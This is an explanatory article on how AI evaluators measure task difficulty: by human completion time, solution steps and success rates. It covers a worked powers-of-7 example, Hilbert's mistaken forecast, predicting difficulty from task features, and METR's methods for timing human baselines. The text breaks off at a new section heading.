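# Measuring task difficulty for AI evaluation: human time, solution steps and what the solver knows

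## What it means to say that a task is difficult

Task difficulty is a measure of how hard it is for an agent to complete a task, where the agent can be a person, an AI model with its tools, or an ordinary computer program. Psychologists have long graded test questions by difficulty, and people who evaluate AI systems now need to do the same so that they can infer what a system can do from the tasks it has solved. These evaluators have not settled on a unit. Some measure how long people take to complete the task, some count the steps in a solution, and some look at how often attempts succeed. These measures can give conflicting results for the same task.

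### Why a score needs a scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and its headline result is normally an average, such as 60% of tasks solved. A reader can conclude very little from that figure without knowing how hard the tasks were. Suppose a system solves 90% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It scores 60% on a benchmark where six in ten tasks are easy and the rest are hard, but 30% on one where only two in ten are easy. The size of the lead between two systems also depends on this mix. A rival that solves 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones leads by 10 points on the easier benchmark and by 20 on the harder one.

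Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put this into a formula. Write z₁, z₂, … zₙ for the difficulties of the n tasks, and s(z) for the system's chance of solving a task of difficulty z. The expected score is then

(s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)) / n.

The function s describes the system and the z's describe the benchmark. The average depends on both, so nobody can recover s from it without knowing the z's. When Sun and colleagues estimated task difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks, they found that ten were far from evenly spread. Evening them out would require shifting the tasks by an average of at least a tenth of the whole range. An uneven spread changes what a benchmark's score means, but it isn't in itself a fault, since the benchmark's makers may have good reason to want mostly hard tasks.

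Harder tasks can greatly lower an agent's score. OSWorld tests whether AI agents can operate a desktop computer, and its developers released a harder successor in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, reached 83.5% on a version of the old test but completed 20.6% of the tasks in the new one. The median task takes a person about two minutes in the old test and about 1.6 hours in the new one. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent called Sai had scored 73% on the new test by late August. A reader who compared that score with Claude's 83.5%, knowing nothing about the tasks, would think Sai was the weaker agent.

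Averages are no better at predicting results on single tasks. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that we can't use this average to estimate separately how likely the model is to solve a very easy AIME question and a very hard one. Averages can also rank systems in the wrong order when the systems have not all attempted the same tasks. In the simulations of *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), rankings by simple average became less accurate as more results went missing and as the gap between easy and hard tasks widened.

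### Complexity and difficulty

*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (José Hernández-Orallo, 2013) distinguishes complexity from difficulty, though people often use the words interchangeably. Complexity usually describes a problem's statement and its solution, while difficulty describes the process of getting from one to the other, and so concerns the agent that has to find the solution. A task can take pages to state and still have an easy solution. The rules of a board game may fit on a card while good play takes years to learn.

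Task difficulty also differs from computational complexity, which describes how the number of operations an algorithm needs grows with the size of its input. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, uses sorting to distinguish the number of operations a program needs to sort a list of a given length from how hard it is for an agent to come up with a way of sorting. Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty for the agent as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable method, including the steps spent trying out and checking candidates, an idea that goes back to the computer scientist Leonid Levin. A task therefore has no definite difficulty until someone decides what counts as acceptable. For example, translating a page of English into bad Spanish is much easier than translating it well.

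A difficulty rating for a single question tacitly assumes that the question comes from a family of questions. Most people would call 30 + 0 an easy sum, and they can judge this because they have in mind the ordinary ways of adding and the many other sums those methods have to handle. If a test consisted of only one sum, an agent could memorise the answer instead of adding.

### Time, steps and success

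According to Hernández-Orallo, researchers can measure a task's difficulty by examining the problem itself, the space of possible solutions that an agent would have to search, or the population of solvers. The measures below all come from observing solvers.

Human time is the wall-clock time that a person with stated skills needs to complete the task successfully. Evaluators measure it by timing human attempts at the task, called baselines. The stated skills matter because an accountant and a nurse will take different times to complete the same tax return. Human time is useful because everyone understands an hour, and the same unit applies to a spreadsheet, a proof and a piece of code. It is also the basis of the "time horizon", which is the human time of tasks that an AI system is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The evaluation group METR (2026) has clarified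 that the time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work by itself.

A step is one operation that a given agent performs without breaking it down further. Solution length is the number of steps in a finished solution, and trace length is the number of all the steps an agent took to get there, including dead ends. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) count eight actions in finding and buying wireless headphones online for under $200, regardless of how many a particular agent needs. If an agent spends 50 actions on a simple errand because it keeps failing at one part, that does not make it a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent takes 80 operations on a 20-operation task because of repeated failures. Step counts also depend on what counts as one step. On the new OSWorld tasks, XLANG Lab found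 that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 190 steps when each step allowed one tool call and 103 when a step could include several, although it made about 482 calls in the latter runs.

A success rate is the share of an agent's independent attempts at a task that succeed. An evaluator can measure it without timing the agent or seeing its working, and can use results from many agents to rank tasks from those that nearly all of them solve to those that none do. But raw rates mislead when the agents differ in ability. If half of a group of weak models fail one task and half of a group of strong models fail another, the failure rates are equal, but the strong models probably had the harder task. For this reason, Sun and colleagues use an item response model, a statistical model that estimates agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties together from the agents' successes and failures. The resulting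 number for each task is its latent difficulty.

### An example: the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026

A small arithmetic problem helps show how these measures relate. The task is to find the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026. The full number has 1,713 digits, but the last two digits of a product depend only on the last two digits of its factors, so a solver can drop the rest at every step. The first four powers of 7 end in 07, 49, 43 and 01. Multiplying a number that ends in 01 by 7 gives one that ends in 07, so the same four endings repeat. Since 2026 = 4 × 506 + 2, the answer is the second ending in the cycle, 49.

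A solver who already knows that the last two digits of the powers of 7 repeat every four powers can find the last two digits of 7^2026 within seconds. She divides 2026 by 4, notes the remainder and writes down 49. A solver who doesn't know about the cycle might start multiplying, see 07 return at the fourth multiplication, realise what this means and do the same division, all in perhaps a minute or two. A third solver who never notices the repetition performs all 2,025 multiplications, which takes over five and a half hours at ten seconds each. A solver using the programming language Python needs only one command, `pow(7, 2026, 100)`, which returns 49 at once. To run it, the computer would need 17 multiplications by the textbook method of repeated squaring, but the user counts one step.

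All four solvers answer the same question correctly, but their solutions range from one step to more than two thousand. Their success rates would also differ. Suppose both people who multiply make a slip once in every thousand multiplications. A slip in this problem carries through to the end unless a later slip cancels it. The person who does all 2,025 multiplications would avoid any slips about 13% of the time, while the one who stops after four would avoid them 99.6% of the time, although they are equally good at multiplying by 7. Zhou and colleagues call the same effect in benchmarks "amalgamation". If one question contains ten simple additions and credit is given only when all ten are right, more agents will fail, although no addition in it has become harder.

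### Three claims about difficulty

In *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Adam Scholl doubted that time could serve as a common unit for every kind of difficulty. A reader agreed that difficulty is hard to characterize and made three claims about it. The arithmetic problem can illustrate each of them.

The reader wrote that you cannot know how hard a problem is until you have solved it, so any measure has to depend on how hard it was to solve. Someone asked for the first time to find the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026 sees an exponent in the thousands and may reasonably expect a day's work. The estimate drops to a minute when they see 07 recur. Even a solution does not settle how hard the problem is, because a solver who works through all 2,025 multiplications gets the correct answer and would rate the problem as very long. The reader allowed for this,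 noting that a measure based on an observed solution can be too high because the solver may have missed an easier way. Taken literally, the claim that you cannot know the difficulty beforehand is slightly too strong. A student of number theory can tell from Euler's theorem, before multiplying anything, that the endings must repeat within 40 steps, though a student who knows this already has most of the solution.

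The reader next claimed that a good measure would capture the "stack trace" of the solution. Programmers use this term for the list of nested operations a computer was in the middle of at a given moment, usually when something went wrong. The reader used it for the mental moves a person had to make to reach the answer. Human time is about the simplest measure of this trace, since it records only how long the moves took in total. Quite different traces can take the same time. A minute on the problem above might consist of four multiplications and a discovery, or of fifty seconds struggling to recall a half-forgotten rule and ten applying it. Measured by human time, five and a half hours of multiplying by 7 would be about as difficult as an afternoon of hard thought, even though a schoolchild could do every step of the multiplication.

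Difficulty also often depends on the agent. In contest mathematics, for example, many problems are easy with the right tool and very hard without it. XLANG Lab compared estimated human times on the new OSWorld tasks with the average partial scores of five AI models. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the models, so human time did help predict difficulty. But of the tasks that a person could finish in under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for the models, and 44.4% were hard. One obstacle was a pop-up window that drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, while an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be. XLANG Lab calls its cut-offs for "easy" and "hard" illustrative, and stronger agents have since attempted the benchmark, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the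 mismatch between human time and difficulty for the models.

Psychology has two terms for much of the difference between the human solvers, "fluid" and "crystallised" ability, which Raymond Cattell introduced in 1943. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) shows from the two men's letters that Cattell took much of the idea from Donald Hebb. Applied to agents in general, crystallised knowledge is the facts, methods and habits that an agent acquired earlier and can use without working them out again. Fluid reasoning is working out what to do when no known method applies. Remembering that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat every four powers is crystallised knowledge, while noticing the pattern for the first time takes fluid reasoning, though even that relies on times tables learned years before.

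An evaluator who sees only the answer 49 cannot tell which of them produced it, and the reader warned in reply that crystallised intelligence often passes for fluid. Changing the problem helps, for example by asking for the last two digits of 3 to the power 2026. An agent that has memorised "the endings repeat every four" will compute 3 squared and answer 09. The correct answer is 29, because the endings of the powers of 3 repeat every twenty. An agent that knows how to look for a cycle will find this one after twenty multiplications.

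## What can be known about a problem's difficulty before it is solved

The LessWrong reader's first claim was that nobody can know how hard a problem is until they have solved it. Evaluators would like to know sooner, partly because finding out is expensive. A benchmark's makers have to run many agents to tell the hard tasks from the easy ones. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running one average agent through SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to Python software, at $350 to $500. A good forecast would save most of that money, but the evidence about an unsolved problem is lopsided.

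### Evidence from solutions and from failures

A solution sets an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. If an agent solves a problem in an hour, and not by a lucky guess, the problem takes that agent at most an hour, given the knowledge and tools it had. Someone may later lower the limit by finding a quicker method. But the limit applies only to agents that resemble the solver. Someone who knows the cycle in the powers of 7 needs only seconds for the arithmetic problem above, but that puts no limit on how long it takes someone who doesn't.

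Failed attempts don't give a comparable lower bound on difficulty. A problem that a mathematician abandons after a year may have needed one more idea or another century of work. Repeated failures put only a loose upper bound on the success rate of the agent that failed. An agent that solves a task 26% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten straight failures are weak evidence even about that agent, and weaker evidence about others.

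Sometimes everyone fails a task because it is broken. A question with a wrong answer key, for example, looks extremely hard. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, which found material faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. Mathematics benchmarks have the same trouble on a smaller scale. When the research organisation Epoch AI had a random sample of its FrontierMath problems reviewed a second time, about one in 20 needed correcting.

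A failed search proves something definite about a problem's difficulty only if it was exhaustive. If a computer tries every sequence of up to 19 moves from a Rubik's cube position and none solves it, that position needs at least 20 moves. People who fail at an open problem in mathematics have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arguments, so their failure doesn't prove that the solution must be long.

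### Why no general rule can bound the length of proofs

For mathematical proofs, part of the reader's claim is a theorem about the length of a statement's shortest proof, which is a solution length in the sense used above.

Take a formal language with k symbols, in which every proof is a finite string and a computer can check whether a given string proves a given statement. Suppose that someone had a computable rule B for bounding proofs. Given any statement S, the rule returns a number B(S), and if S has a proof at all, it has one of at most B(S) symbols. The rule may overestimate wildly, so long as it never underestimates. A computer could then decide whether any statement is a theorem:

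1. Compute B(S).
2. List every string of up to B(S) symbols. There are k + k² + … + k^B(S) of them, usually far too many to list in practice but still a finite number.
3. Check each string. If one of them proves S, then S is a theorem. If none does, S has no proof of any length, because any theorem would have had a proof on the list.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard formal language for reasoning about "all" and "some"), whether it has a proof. If we could compute a limit on the length of proof each theorem needs, a program could do this by checking every proof within the limit. So for any computable limit, some theorem has no proof that fits within it. For example, a limit of ten to the power of the number of symbols in the statement is too small for some theorems.

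For any theorem, checking all strings in order of length until one is a proof gives the length of the shortest proof. But this procedure finds the difficulty by solving the problem, and it runs forever if the statement has no proof.

The argument rules out a single rule that works for all statements, but an evaluator doesn't need one that general. Many familiar classes of task have known limits on the number of steps they require. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 single-digit multiplications and some adding, whatever the digits are. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and in 2010 Tomas Rokicki and three collaborators proved that 20 moves are enough to solve any of them, counting a half turn as one move. That bound doesn't limit the effort of finding a solution, however, and a beginner can spend days on a cube that is 15 moves from solved.

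The argument also does not identify any theorem with an enormous proof, let alone one that mathematicians care about. It leaves open whether experts can judge the difficulty of the problems they work on. To find out, we have to look at their record of such judgments.

### Hilbert's forecast

David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the early twentieth century, made a well-known forecast of this kind in a lecture at Göttingen in about 1920. Carl Ludwig Siegel heard it as a student. Constance Reid tells the story in her biography of Hilbert, in a passage that Cosgrave quotes at length in *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*. Hilbert wanted examples of problems in number theory that look simple and turn out to be incredibly difficult, and he chose three:

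- The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. It implies precise estimates of how the prime numbers are spread out.
- Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.
- The third problem was to prove that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it does not solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

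Hilbert told an audience that there had been much recent progress on the Riemann hypothesis and that he hoped to live to see a proof. He said that Fermat's last theorem seemed to need entirely new methods, but that the youngest people in the room might live to see it proved. He said that nobody there would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental.

Mathematicians solved the three problems in the reverse order. In 1929 Aleksandr Gelfond proved a theorem that covers 2 to the power √−2. Siegel used Gelfond's work to settle the case of 2 to the power √2 but refused to publish, because he was sure that Gelfond would prove it himself. Rodion Kuzmin published a proof first, in 1930, a date that ProofWiki's *Gelfond-Schneider Constant is Transcendental/Historical Note* also gives. Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis remained unproved until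 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later.

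Hilbert's guess about Fermat was reasonable, since an 18-year-old student in 1920 would have been 92 when Wiles finished. His guess about 2 to the power √2 was badly wrong, and Cosgrave's sketch of Gelfond's method helps to explain why. The sketch covers the related question of whether e^π, which is one of the values of −1 to the power −i, is transcendental. Suppose it were not. Then the function e^(πz) would take non-transcendental values at every point z = a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Gelfond wrote the function as a series built on those points. The nth coefficient is at most about e^(−n log n) in size, but unless it is zero, it must also be at least about e^(−½ n log n). Both bounds cannot hold for large n, so the coefficients are eventually all zero. That would make e^(πz) a polynomial, which it isn't.

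George Pólya had used the same kind of series in 1916 to prove a theorem about functions whose values at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on are whole numbers, so an important part of the method was already available when Hilbert gave his lecture. Hilbert had written in 1900 that problems like this one "must lead us to entirely new methods", but he couldn't have known how soon those methods would be found.

He judged the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis by recent progress. G. H. Hardy had proved in 1914 that infinitely many of the zeros lie on the line, which sounds close to proving that they all do. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the 2026 argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If so, much of what the argument uses did not exist in any form in 1920.

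This anecdote shows that one of the people in the world best placed to judge could get the order of difficulty of three famous problems backwards. But it is a single case that people retell because the forecast failed, so we can't use it to estimate how often experts misjudge problems. It also depends on Siegel's memory, though he reminded Hilbert of the remark about ten years later, when he wrote to him about the proof.

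### Why the date of a solution is a poor measure

The date of a solution depends not only on a problem's difficulty but also on when someone posed it, how many people worked on it and what tools they had. The fact that the Riemann hypothesis stayed open longest after the lecture therefore doesn't show that it was the hardest of the three. Ranking the problems by total time open would instead make Fermat's last theorem the hardest, at about 357 years, compared with 167 for the Riemann hypothesis and 30 for Hilbert's question about 2 to the power √2.

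Hilbert was also forecasting dates, so he could have judged the difficulty correctly and still got the dates wrong by misjudging who would take an interest. A hard problem that attracts hundreds of specialists may be solved before an easier one that nobody tries.

AI systems have made dates even less informative about difficulty. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once, so they share a release date regardless of how hard each one was. Torres notes that most of them came from a single prompt. Alpöge's proof took months of repeated work with Claude, guided by an expert. He said the timing of the announcement was subject to a constraint he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership, so the exact day partly reflects something other than mathematics.

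### How well task authors' ratings match AI results

Benchmark authors can judge difficulty more easily than Hilbert could, because their tasks take hours or days and they usually already have a solution when they rate a task.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each task's author rates it easy, medium or hard. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, compared these ratings with the published pass rates of AI agents and found a correlation of −0.46. Tasks rated harder tended to have lower pass rates, but the ratings account for only about a fifth of the variation. The ratings still reflected a real difference in whether an agent had to read the output of some commands before it could decide what to do next. Nine of the 11 sampled tasks rated hard needed more than one round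 of commands for this reason, compared with eight of the 28 rated easy or medium.

Other benchmarks use language models to generate tasks in bulk and label their difficulty during generation. Huang and colleagues point out that such a label records the difficulty the designers requested. The labels' correlations with pass rates were only −0.07 to −0.11, so asking a model for a hard task evidently does little to produce one.

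Expert ratings did better at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, though it had only six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* compares the AI results with difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that AI systems solved were rated no harder than ones such systems could already solve, and the sixth, which they failed, was rated much harder than any they had solved before. However, Olympiad problems come with official solutions, so a rater can study how each solution works. Neither comparison tests whether anyone can judge the difficulty of a problem that nobody has solved.

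### Expert estimates, prices and checklists

An evaluator with a new task and no AI results can start by asking an expert how long it would take, as METR does for some of the tasks in its suite. Expert reviewers can also check an author's difficulty rating, as they do for FrontierMath. Such estimates take little effort and are most trustworthy when the expert has done many similar tasks.

Prices turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance software jobs that OpenAI introduced in 2025. The jobs came from the website Upwork, where clients had paid between $50 and $32,000 for each one. A fee depends on what the work is worth to the client and on who else is willing to do it. A company might pay a lot for a simple repair to its checkout page, and very little to fix a subtle fault that affects a handful of users.

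Checklists can help an author notice when a task is hard for the wrong reason. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) offers a guideline based on reviewing submissions to Terminal-Bench, and distinguishes conceptual difficulty from clerical difficulty. A task is conceptually difficult if the agent has to work out an approach and recover when it goes wrong. It is clerically difficult if agents fail over details such as putting a dollar sign in a field where the tests expected a bare number. In Bercovich's view, making a task bigger or adding a half-hour wait for a program to compile doesn't make it conceptually harder.

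In the same guideline, Bercovich warns that a task's author may rely on knowledge the solver lacks. Someone who has planted a fault in a system can write a solution that repairs it without running any command that would reveal it. The task then seems fair to its author, even though an agent that starts from the instructions has no way of finding out what is wrong. Bercovich therefore looks for reference solutions that run commands to find the fault before repairing it. This is a good test of whether a task can be solved from the information given, but an author can apply it only after writing a solution.

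The draft rules for Terminal-Bench 3 base the level of difficulty on human experts, and they class a task as too easy if an average undergraduate could finish it in under a few days. Bercovich accepts this as a starting point but doubts that it applies to AI. A language model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but it may get stuck in a text editor. In one case GPT-5 kept opening files in the editor nano and then couldn't operate it. Bercovich concludes that testing a task on models is the best diagnostic available, and that it often shows the task author's expectation to be wrong. Many tasks that seemed reasonable for Terminal-Bench 2.0 would already have been too easy by April 2026.

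### Predicting difficulty from a task's features

Another approach is to learn from past results which kinds of tasks agents find hard, and use that to predict the difficulty of new tasks. Ge and colleagues tried this on four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Pro (a harder set of software repairs) and GSO (in which the agent has to make a program run faster).

They hid a fifth of a benchmark's tasks at a time and fitted an item response model to agents' results on the rest. In this model, an agent with ability θ solves a task of difficulty β with probability

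1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

They then fitted a linear formula that predicts a task's difficulty, β, from its features. The formula estimates the difficulty of each hidden task without using any agent's results on the hidden tasks. Combining this estimate with an agent's known ability gives the agent's predicted chance of success.

Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced most of the features by grading each task on qualities such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easy it is to check the work. A second model explored the software repository, the collection of files that the agent has to change. Ge and colleagues also tried embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text.

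They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the AUC for the graded features as the predictor received more information. The "agent's average" column uses each agent's average success rate as the prediction for every task. The last column uses difficulties estimated from all the results, including those on the hidden tasks, and is the best this kind of model can do.

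| Benchmark | Agent's average | Problem statement | + repository | + tests | + solution | Difficulty from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.833 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

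With all four sources, the predictor covered 56% of the distance between the agent's average and the best possible score on SWE-bench Verified, and between 28% and 36% on the other benchmarks. The problem statement alone didn't help on GSO, which makes sense because a request to speed up a program doesn't show which parts of it are slow.

Only the first two sources are sure to exist before anyone has solved the task, because the tests often depend on the solution. SWE-bench takes its tests from the same code change that resolved the original issue. GSO requires the agent's program to reach at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version, so it has no standard for passing until an expert has written one. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests and the solution contributed 0.048 of the 0.059 that the predictor gained beyond the problem statement. On GSO they contributed nearly all of the gain, and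 on Terminal-Bench they contributed very little. A benchmark designer who has already written solutions can use all of the sources.

The formula's predictions were weaker when Ge and colleagues trained it on three benchmarks and applied it to the fourth, even though it used features of the tests and solutions. The best AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, whereas known difficulties would have given about 0.91 on each. The researchers recommend treating such predictions as a coarse first estimate.

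AUC also makes a predictor look better than it is. In a follow-up with 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, Krsteski and Meyer gave every task the same difficulty and still got an AUC of 0.715. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so a predictor can rank attempts quite well using only the agent's identity. This is also why the "agent's average" scores in the table are so far above 0.5.

To avoid this, Krsteski and Meyer measured how well predicted difficulty ranks the tasks within a benchmark. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a short piece of reasoning about each task from its description, without a reference solution, and then used smaller models to measure how predictable each word of that reasoning was. Predictions based on these measurements and other features of the description had a rank correlation of 0.399 with the difficulties estimated from agents' results, where 1 would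 be a perfect match. For benchmarks that the predictor had not seen, the correlation was 0.225. The length of the description alone gave about 0.1. In a similar run with slightly higher correlations, the predictor picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time, or 60% when the benchmark was new to it, compared with 50% for random guessing.

That is a modest gain over guessing, but Krsteski and Meyer estimate that the predictions use only a twenty-fifth of the tokens (the units of text that models process) needed to run ten attempts at each task. Once results arrive, a large prediction error can also suggest that a task is flawed. Their predictor rated one SWE-bench task, from the web framework Django, as about average in difficulty, but agents succeeded in only 9% of attempts. OpenAI's auditors had flagged that task because its description left out information that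 the solver needed.

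## Timing people at the task

An evaluator can pay people to do the task and time them instead of relying on a forecast. The measured time depends on who does the task, what help they have, when the clock runs, what counts as success and how the evaluator combines several attempts.

METR's software suite, which it uses to measure time horizons, shows how these decisions work in practice. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the first version, for which they used more than 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours. Its 170 tasks came mainly from three sets:

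- SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take people up to about 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password.
- HCAST has tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take between a minute and 30 hours. The suite used 97 of them.
- RE-Bench has seven research problems in machine learning, each meant to take an expert about eight hours.

In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, all of the additions coming from HCAST.

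### Choosing whose time counts

METR mostly times contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Using professionals keeps training time out of the measurement. A beginner might need a month to learn enough programming for a one-hour task, and that month would be a poor measure of the task's difficulty.

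"Skilled professional" still covers a wide range of ability. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors, while Kwa and colleagues think their contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. A two-hour rating therefore means two hours for this group.

The contractors are also new to the project, and people who already know it can be many times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could complete in two hours. Newcomers make a fair comparison with an AI agent that also starts with only the instructions. A company that wants to know how much staff time an agent would save should time its own staff.

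### Giving people the same instructions and tools

The contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and for HCAST they worked on the same software platform. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. If people had a better task description or more convenient tools, they would be timed on an easier task than the one the AI attempted.

However, an unfamiliar platform adds to the time people take. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task rated at ten minutes may therefore include only two and a half minutes of work on the problem. The same overhead is a small share of an eight-hour task, so short tasks look harder relative to long ones than they are.

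AI tools are the main exception to equal treatment. METR didn't let people use them on HCAST tasks but did on RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores on RE-Bench may be higher as a result. Professionals increasingly work with AI, so banning it makes the test less like their job. But allowing it means timing a person and an AI model together, so the result changes whenever the model does.

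In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people one research task, making a program for training a language model run faster, and randomly assigned each of them to work with one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. An evaluator who timed only the Opus 4.6 group would therefore have rated the same task nearly twice as long as an evaluator who timed only the Fable 5 group.

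### Deciding when the clock runs

Some tasks include long waits, for example while a model trains or a program compiles. A task that takes 20 minutes of typing and thinking plus three hours of computation has an active time of 20 minutes and a wall-clock time of 200 minutes. Wall-clock time is simple to record, and a manager can use it to predict when the result will be ready. Active time is a better guide to the labour that an AI could replace. METR used active time in the study of the two Anthropic models, where each person had eight active hours. An evaluator who records both can show how much of a long time rating comes from waiting.

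The evaluator must also decide when to start the clock. METR's usual set-up adds between a few seconds and a few tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much when a SWAA task takes two seconds. Kwa and colleagues therefore built a separate web app for SWAA and had METR employees do the tasks. The timer started after the employees had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer.

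RE-Bench gave people a fixed eight hours per task to get the best score they could, because its tasks have no natural end. A program, for example, can always run a little faster. METR rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours and counts an AI's attempt as a success if it matches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. This gives open-ended tasks a usable human time, but the rating can't show whether experts would find some of the seven tasks much harder than others.

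Evaluators also have to decide how much work to time as a single task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each and finish in an hour. It reserves long ratings for work that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals another fault.

### Scoring the result

A time is useful only if the person completed the task. In METR's suite, a program marks every attempt by the same standard, whether by a person or an AI agent. Where the program gives a score on a scale, METR sets a target score that people try to reach. Automatic marking is cheap and consistent, but it limits the suite to tasks that a program can mark.

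Human markers can handle a wider range of work, provided they know enough about it. In a side experiment, Kwa and colleagues had people review solutions to real problems in METR's code. Scores from different maintainers correlated at 88% to 91%, while contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%. Inconsistent marking affects the human time as well as the pass rate, because METR averages the times of successful attempts only. If a marker wrongly fails the slowest correct solution, the task's time rating goes down.

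### Combining the attempts

According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR typically collects about four attempts per task. It discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the n successful times, which is the nth root of their product.

Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because the times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. One person may take three times as long as the others, but no time can fall below zero, so the slowest people pull an ordinary average upwards. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI performance better. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make the time ratings about 25% longer.

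Suppose four people attempt a task. Three succeed, after 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and the fourth stops without a solution after 120. METR's method ignores the fourth person and gives

(40 × 60 × 90)^(1/3) = 60 minutes.

The arithmetic mean of the three successful attempts is about 63 minutes. Both figures leave out the longest attempt, although it is evidence that some people need more than two hours.

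Survival analysis can use that evidence. Medical researchers developed many of its methods for trials that end while some patients are still alive, and it treats the failure as unfinished work. The simplest version assumes that the times are exponentially distributed, so that someone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next minute however long they have been at it. If the mean time is m, the probability density of finishing at time t is e^(−t/m)/m, and the probability of still being at work at time t is e^(−t/m). Multiplying the terms for the three successes and the failure gives the likelihood of the data:

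e^(−(40 + 60 + 90 + 120)/m) / m³ = e^(−310/m) / m³.

This is largest when m = 310/3, or about 103 minutes, so the estimate is everyone's total working time divided by the number of successes.

The fair comparison is with the arithmetic mean, since both figures are means, and including the failure raises the mean by 63%. But the exponential assumption is crude. It implies that a person is more likely to finish in the first minute than in any later one, which can't be right for a task that takes several minutes just to read. Fitting a log-normal distribution to the same four attempts gives a geometric mean of about 77 minutes, compared with 60 without the failure.

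Both calculations assume that the fourth person would have succeeded eventually and stopped for reasons unrelated to how the work was going. If that person had lost interest after ten minutes, the exponential estimate would be 200/3, or about 67 minutes, even though the task was no easier. Someone who submits a wrong answer thinking it is right doesn't fit the assumption well either, because they did not intend to continue.

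### When nobody has timed the task

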